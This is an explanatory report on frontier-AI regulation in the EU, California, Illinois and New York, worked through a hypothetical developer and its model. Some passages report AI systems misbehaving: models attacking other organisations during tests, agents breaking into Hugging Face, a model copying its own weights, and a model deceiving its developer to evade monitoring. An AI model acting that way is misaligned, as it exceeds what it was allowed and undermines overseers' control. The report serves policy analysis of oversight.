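Notification brings a provider under Article 55, which imposes four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. As set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an online copy of the text, the provider must:

- evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
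- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattacks.

The guidelines interpret "serious incident" broadly to include serious security breaches connected with the model, such as a cyberattack, a theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights to an outside machine. A malfunction also counts if it leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

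The second duty expressly covers risks from development. The Commission interprets it as requiring Tern to assess and limit Plover's risks even during the months when only Tern's employees can use Plover. Chinese providers have no such duty under the filing system.

The Act is less clear about a model that Tern never intends to sell. It applies to models on the EU market, but the Commission also counts internal use if the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act would therefore cover a bank that trained its own model to decide who gets a loan. A model built and used only for scientific research is exempt. A company that used an unreleased model to help design its next one would fall between these cases. This uncertainty is worrying because such a model could be more capable than any on the market.

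### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

Article 55 does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how many days "without undue delay" allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and other groups. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, so providers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it.

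The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. It requires them to write a framework that explains their general approach to assessing and limiting their models' risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such framework. A provider must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before releasing the model, and then give the AI Office a copy.

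The company next identifies the model's systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights.

For each risk, the company defines tiers, mainly by what the model can do. Tern might place a model in its first hacking tier if it can attack a poorly protected small business, and in the second if it can break into a bank. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so that the company has to think ahead. Tern must work out which safeguards each tier needs, leave a margin for errors in its tests, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, Tern must take measures such as restricting access or withholding the model.

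This resembles OpenAI's voluntary High and Critical thresholds and shares their weakness, because the company sets the tiers and judges its own results. But Tern must explain its judgment to a regulator in a model report, which describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release. The AI Office should receive the report by the release date, although the Code allows a delay of up to 15 working days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report. A company's most capable models normally need an updated report every six months.

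The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

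While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab 48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and said the rest, especially the copyright rules, was harmful to innovation.

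A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. According to the guidelines, it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about its work. When monitoring signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine if they have carried out their commitments. These incentives put pressure on companies to sign the voluntary Code, but a company with good safeguards of its own can still lawfully decline.

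### Plover from planning to release

Suppose Tern signs the Code, plans Plover at the start of 2027 and rents extra chips for the later training so that it can release the model in October. The main dates would be:

| Date | Event | What Tern must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Tern estimates that training will take 1.1 × 10^26 operations | Notify the Commission by 18 January (Act) |
| 15 January | Tern sends the notice | Finish its framework by 12 February and give it to the AI Office within five working days (Code) |
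| 1 March | Pre-training starts | Assess and limit risks continuously; protect the weights (Act) |
| 31 August | Later training ends | Complete the tests, normally with outside evaluators, and decide whether the risk is acceptable (Code) |
| 1 October | Plover goes on sale in the EU | Have its documentation, copyright policy, training summary and EU representative in place (Act); submit the model report (Code) |
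| 8 November | Tern learns that someone has stolen the weights | Send a first incident report by 13 November (Code) |
| 1 April 2028 | Plover has been on sale for six months | Update the model report, if Plover is still among Tern's most capable models (Code) |

Tern never has to wait for permission, but the AI Office would have had more than eight months to ask questions. Biden's reporting rule might have given the US Commerce Department far less warning. The guidelines encourage informal contact during training, so a provider can learn of an objection before it has spent all its money.

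Tern would still have these duties if it published Plover's weights. Providers of smaller open models don't have to keep the technical documentation or appoint a representative, but that exemption no longer applies once a model carries systemic risk.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Because later versions count as the same model, the 2027 deadline can also apply to new releases. If Tern had launched a model called Dunlin in June 2025 and sold a much improved version in November 2026, the improved version might not have to comply until August 2027. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether a release qualified for the later deadline, since companies rarely disclose which pre-training run a product comes from.

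The Commission chose this broad definition for legal certainty, because nobody has found a good way to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. That is understandable, but the rule is generous when developers put so much compute into later training. The gap it leaves will close in August 2027.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many businesses adapt models that others have trained. The Commission does not want all of them to take on a provider's duties, so its guidelines apply those duties only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change usually meets this test if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

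Suppose a company called Heron buys a copy of Plover and trains it further on engineering data. If Heron uses less than a third of Plover's 1.06 × 10^26 operations, or about 3.5 × 10^25, Tern normally remains the only provider. If Heron uses more, it becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. Its documentation only has to cover its own changes and the data it used for them.

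If Heron doesn't know how much compute Tern used and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Heron would then become a provider after about a tenth as much training. A modifier of a very large model therefore has a good reason to ask its supplier for the figure. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^23 operations.

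The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications met the test and described it as mainly forward-looking. A proportional rule is fair to small models, since a given change takes more compute in a larger model. But it's a poor guide to danger, because someone could use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests for weapons instructions. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that this person had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But it would first have to find them, and someone who wants the model for a crime is unlikely to notify anyone.

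### Are the duties too vague or too heavy?

Lawyers have complained that the Act is vague about both general-purpose models and systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that the guidelines don't define "significant generality", which a model must have to count as general-purpose. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, which builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it.

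The European Commission replies in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the guidelines give companies legal certainty about when and how they must comply. The guidelines are fairly clear about who is covered. A provider can calculate its compute, and the guidelines give examples of models that exceed 10^23 operations but do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the remaining vagueness is probably deliberate, so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

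That defence is less convincing for Article 55. Tern can easily establish that Plover is covered, but it can't calculate whether its cybersecurity is "adequate". The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company that wants more certainty can follow the Code, which is much more specific.

The Code raises a different legal problem. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen about an earlier draft, cites rulings that only the EU's legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject. The concern is also relevant to the final text, because the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, but discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory must consider. A signatory must also look for other risks, so it can't ignore discrimination in recruitment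 software, but it has more freedom to conclude that the risk is not systemic. The Code remains within the limits of the Act as long as the Commission can challenge that conclusion.

The burden depends largely on the duty. Sending a compute estimate costs almost nothing. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, securing its weights against well-equipped thieves and watching for incidents can be expensive, but a company that can afford 10^25 operations can usually afford these too, and a responsible one would do most of them anyway. Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act deserves more attention than the cost, because a duty that legislators did not approve is objectionable even when it costs little. The complaint is weaker, however, because Meta was free not to sign the Code.

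The Commission also made concessions. It could not fine anyone during the first year, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers did not have to retrain older models to correct past practices where this would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The Commission also planned to make allowances for the shortage of experienced outside evaluators. These concessions were reasonable for companies trying to comply, but they left the duties without a financial penalty for a year.

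### Enforcement since August 2026

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Office can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The Commission can also have a model recalled from the market.

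Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a provider with a turnover of €500 million or less, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. A provider risks a fine for breaking its duties, withholding information, giving false answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to fix a problem.

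The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

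Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The number of companies that had missed the comparatively simple duty to publish a summary, a year after it took effect for new models, suggests that informal contact alone was not enough. According to Arab 48, the recipients included Chinese companies.

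The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 lets the Commission require documents from providers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. For some AI systems, by contrast, a provider may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find problems that a company leaves out of its answers.

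In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report, quotes her as saying that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. OpenAI had released Astra a month earlier, after rating it Critical for hacking. The Act does not automatically ban such releases, and the Code allows them if the provider can justify its judgment that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

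Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such attacks, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that a model still in testing is not covered. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, and a duty to give notice before training would be odd if the Act applied only from release. The Commission's broader reading is the better one, but no court has yet confirmed it. The company's argument is weakest when the model in testing comes from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale, because the Commission then regards them as one model.

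Virkkunen also told reporters that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't mention outside experts. The Code requires outside testing, with exceptions, so the Commission can hold OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed it, to that commitment more easily than a company that didn't.

The companies answered the first requests, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies in November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

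Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She thought one reason was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Stricter deadlines can't fix that, because deadlines under the Code run from the day a company learns of its model's involvement. She added that requests for information were always the first step and that the Commission could also open investigations.

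## California and Illinois: published frameworks, incident reports and audits

California's legislature passed its first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. In 2026 Illinois copied much of SB 53 and added a yearly outside audit.

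### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Plover, the model of the imaginary Tern Labs, would have been covered. Its training took 1.06 × 10^26 operations, which would have cost about $119 million on H100 chips running at half their peak speed and rented for $2 an hour each.

The bill mainly required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Courts already apply this standard in negligence cases. If Tern had written a weak safety plan and followed it perfectly, a court could still have found that a careful developer would have done more.

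Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly and completely. According to LegiPlex, a legislative database, the developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the attorney general. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, not to copies run by others who had downloaded the model's weights.

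In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model was not used in a high-risk setting. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that he instead set up a working group to study the subject.

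Wiener replied that the message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that the veto left the largest developers without binding restrictions, because voluntary commitments cannot be enforced.

A small model trained on biological data can be dangerous, which is why President Biden's 2023 order set a much lower threshold for such models. That risk is a reason to add a lower threshold rather than exempt the largest models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, keeps the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and has no lower one for specialised models. Newsom's objection about high-risk settings is stronger for a chatbot that summarises emails than for the theft of a model's weights, which can happen before the model has any users.

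### What developers must publish under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
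- reducing the risks that the tests reveal;
- reviewing risks and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting unreleased weights against theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
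- making sure that the company carries out its own procedures;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model getting around its overseers.

Describing an approach is a light duty. Under the fifth item, for example, Tern must explain its approach to outside assessment, but the law does not specify how many assessors Tern must hire or what they must test.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the developer's revenue is $500 million or less, the report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

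A developer can put all this in the model's system card. The developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, and the state can learn from them about models that only a company's employees can use. A company that made no assessments would have no summaries to send, which was also a weakness of the 2023 federal order. But California requires the company's framework to explain how it assesses internal use, so skipping the assessment would violate the company's own framework.

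### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer of any size has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
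- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If thieves copied Plover's weights, Tern would have five days to report the theft under the EU's Code of Practice. In California, the theft would not count as a reportable incident until someone was hurt, and by then the copies might have spread widely. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It depends on whether the catastrophic risk has materially increased, and Tern itself would be the first to judge that.

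Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to avoid identifying them.

SB 53 creates no inspectors, so employees are an important source of information that the company does not control. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If Tern fires such an employee and she proves that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, Tern must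 show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A technician who maintains Tern's chips would probably not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might protect him.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The person who raised the concern gets an update each month, and the company's officers and directors see the reports each quarter, unless the accusation is against them.

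### A law that enforces the company's own promises

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a company is at least €15 million. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so SB 53 itself sets no fine for one that illegally conceals an incident.

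SB 53 does not set a level of safety that models must reach. Suppose Tern's framework promises not to release Plover if novices using it can complete more than 20% of the steps for making a toxin. In the test, they complete 30%. Releasing Plover anyway would violate SB 53. If the framework had set the limit at 40%, or had promised only to "weigh the results carefully", the same release would be lawful. Tern's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove numbers from the framework.

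Tern can also change its framework. The law requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the law would let Tern raise its limit on 1 October, release Plover the next day and explain the change at the end of the month.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law as requiring companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, notes that SB 53 left out the "kill switch" and outside audits that earlier proposals included.

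There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because a state that can't yet say what safety standard to set can still require companies to describe their methods and punish them for lying. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But if regulators learn what good practice looks like and never require it, companies with weak frameworks can keep them.

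Developers have also put their legal compliance commitments and their voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can put its strongest promises, such as a promise to halt development, in a voluntary document that it hopes the attorney general cannot enforce.

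A court might not accept that a company's voluntary policies are separate from its SB 53 framework. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policies also fit that definition. The law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk also applies wherever the company makes them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

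Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the High threshold for hacking capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold but was applying the corresponding safeguards anyway.

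The Midas Project argued that the High rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have these in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

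OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework's wording ambiguous.

This evidence does not prove a violation, because a court could accept OpenAI's reading. But OpenAI should have clarified the text before the release. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favor on the day it releases a model, the duty to follow its framework does little to constrain it. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework.

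The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Johnston raised the issue again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models involved had worked independently for days, so they seemed to need the extra safeguards even on OpenAI's narrower reading. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached the framework's Critical level, but promised a technical report (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The attack does not show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because it involved different models.

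In August, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal, since OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI was already building such monitoring, so the amendment might have cost its competitors more. It would still be an improvement, because it would require a specific precaution whether or not a company had promised it.

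### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had been preparing to enforce AI laws since at least November 2025, when Jenner & Block reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI a subpoena around the start of October. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

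Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He based his two claims on older laws, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second is under public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or disturb a whole community.

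The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, so violating it might also support the claim of unlawful business practices. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only a civil penalty, but in this suit Attorney General Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from its risky practices.

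The unfair competition claim carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant for the penalty to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The orders could therefore matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

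Bonta's office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state was struggling to find out what had happened inside a company that already had to publish a framework and report incidents. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could have given the state another source of information.

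### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5.

The Illinois act includes the main requirements of California's law: a framework, a transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's attorney general oversee and enforce the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

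Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's requirements on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers take effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York do not require this. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. The state and the public should therefore learn something from each audit, but a published report's usefulness will depend on how much the developer can redact.

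Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a shift away from relying only on what developers report about themselves. Suppose Tern's framework requires two employees to approve any access to Plover's weights, and an auditor finds from the logs that 14 of last year's 900 accesses had only one approval. No outsider could have discovered this from Tern's transparency report, and Tern's managers might not have known either. The auditor could also check whether Tern ran the safety tests it described and whether the published scores match the records.

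If the framework promised only "appropriate controls" on access, the auditor would have much less to check. A clean audit would mean that Tern had done what it promised, but Plover could still be unsafe. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked compliance with a law that also required reasonable care. The Illinois audit has no such standard, so it is easier to pass if the framework is vague.

A yearly audit can also come too late to affect a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and the much more capable Astra in September. An auditor who arrived the following January might find faults in how OpenAI handled both, but both would already be out. The audit would still be useful for lasting problems, such as weak protection of the model weights, and expecting one gives staff a reason to keep good records.

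The results could matter outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. If Tern used one framework in all three states and its Illinois auditor reported a violation, California's attorney general could use the report as a lead and seek a penalty under SB 53.

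### California's verifiers and its register of auditors

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405. Unlike the Illinois act, neither requires frontier developers to undergo an audit.

SB 813 sets up a voluntary system, under California's Government Operations Agency, for independent verification organisations that assess AI models and systems. According to the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires these organisations to have appropriate expertise and carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification, sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported it, and several technology trade associations opposed it.

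The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the verifiers "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes their task more narrowly, as assessing compliance with state law.

The committee's version would be much more useful for frontier models. Someone checking only compliance with SB 53 would compare Tern's conduct with its promises, but a verifier who could look beyond the minimum could also report that the promises were too weak. However, the system is voluntary, and a developer with a poor framework has the least reason to ask for an assessment. SB 813 will probably improve safety most if large customers, insurers or government buyers insist on assessments.

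AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, unlike the proposed registers of models, and sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Tern could use the register to choose an auditor for its Illinois audit, if the auditor also met Illinois' requirements. The governor's office described the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits and assessments of AI, according to local journalist Richard Ramos. Federal bills of 2026 would go further and license verifiers.

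### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

An auditor who depends on the audited company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose Tern pays an audit firm, Sandpiper, $2 million a year, and Sandpiper hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If Sandpiper reports that Tern ignored its framework, Sandpiper could lose $10 million in fees. Other developers might also avoid a firm known for harsh reports, and there are too few developers for Sandpiper to easily replace the lost business.

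Sandpiper also has a reputation to protect, because customers and regulators would stop trusting its reports if they learned it had concealed a serious violation. But this deters Sandpiper only if someone else is likely to discover the violation. The credit rating agencies that McKernon and colleagues cited as a warning had the same conflict of interest, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

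Experimental evidence on auditing comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, auditors were instead randomly assigned to some plants and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors later earned more for accuracy. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

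The experiment shows that paid auditors can report honestly under better rules, even when they come from the same profession that had been giving false reports. It changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

States could use the same rules for AI audits. Illinois could assign an auditor to each developer, or let the developer choose one but prevent it from dismissing that auditor for several years. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying their auditors directly, much as large developers share the costs of New York's AI office. California could remove auditors from its register for false reports, but it would have to re-examine some of their work to find those reports.

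Assigned auditors would create other problems. Tern would worry about a firm that had worked for a competitor the month before, and the few people who understand frontier models well often have ties to the companies that build them. Confidentiality rules and waiting periods before an auditor can join a developer would help, but would also shrink the supply of auditors.

An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a pollution measurement. A second auditor can recount the approvals in Tern's access log and will get the same number if the first auditor was honest. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether Tern's safeguards were adequate, because tests for dangerous abilities still leave a lot to judgment. A lenient auditor could therefore help Tern without writing anything provably false. If a state lets developers choose their own auditors, it can put more trust in the logs and test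 records they check than in the auditors' opinion that a model is safe.

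## New York: a register of large frontier developers

New York is setting up a state register of the largest frontier developers. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of supervision. The act also copies California's requirements for a framework and a transparency report. Unlike California, New York has created an office to supervise developers, with the power to write further rules. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

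### What a developer has to file

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's online copy, lists the contents of the disclosure statement. Tern Labs, the imaginary developer of the Plover model, would have to give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- a list of its main owners;
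- the names and details of a main contact, who receives questions from government bodies, and two substitutes.

If Tern is a private company, it must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. Suppose Tern's founder holds 40%, a cloud company 12%, a foreign investment fund 6% and an early employee 3%. Tern would have to list the first three but not the employee. It would also have to list an investor that sold an 8% stake in 2024.

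If Tern or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%, and the list may well be empty. Federal securities law already requires investors to disclose stakes of more than 5% in listed companies, so the state loses less information than an empty list suggests.

Officials can use the list of owners to see who might influence Tern. The list may also help them check whether Tern is a large developer, since the revenue of companies under common control with Tern counts toward the $500 million threshold.

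Tern must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or if the information in the statement changes materially. If Tern filed in January 2027 and a new investor bought 6% that March, Tern should file again then rather than wait until 2029.

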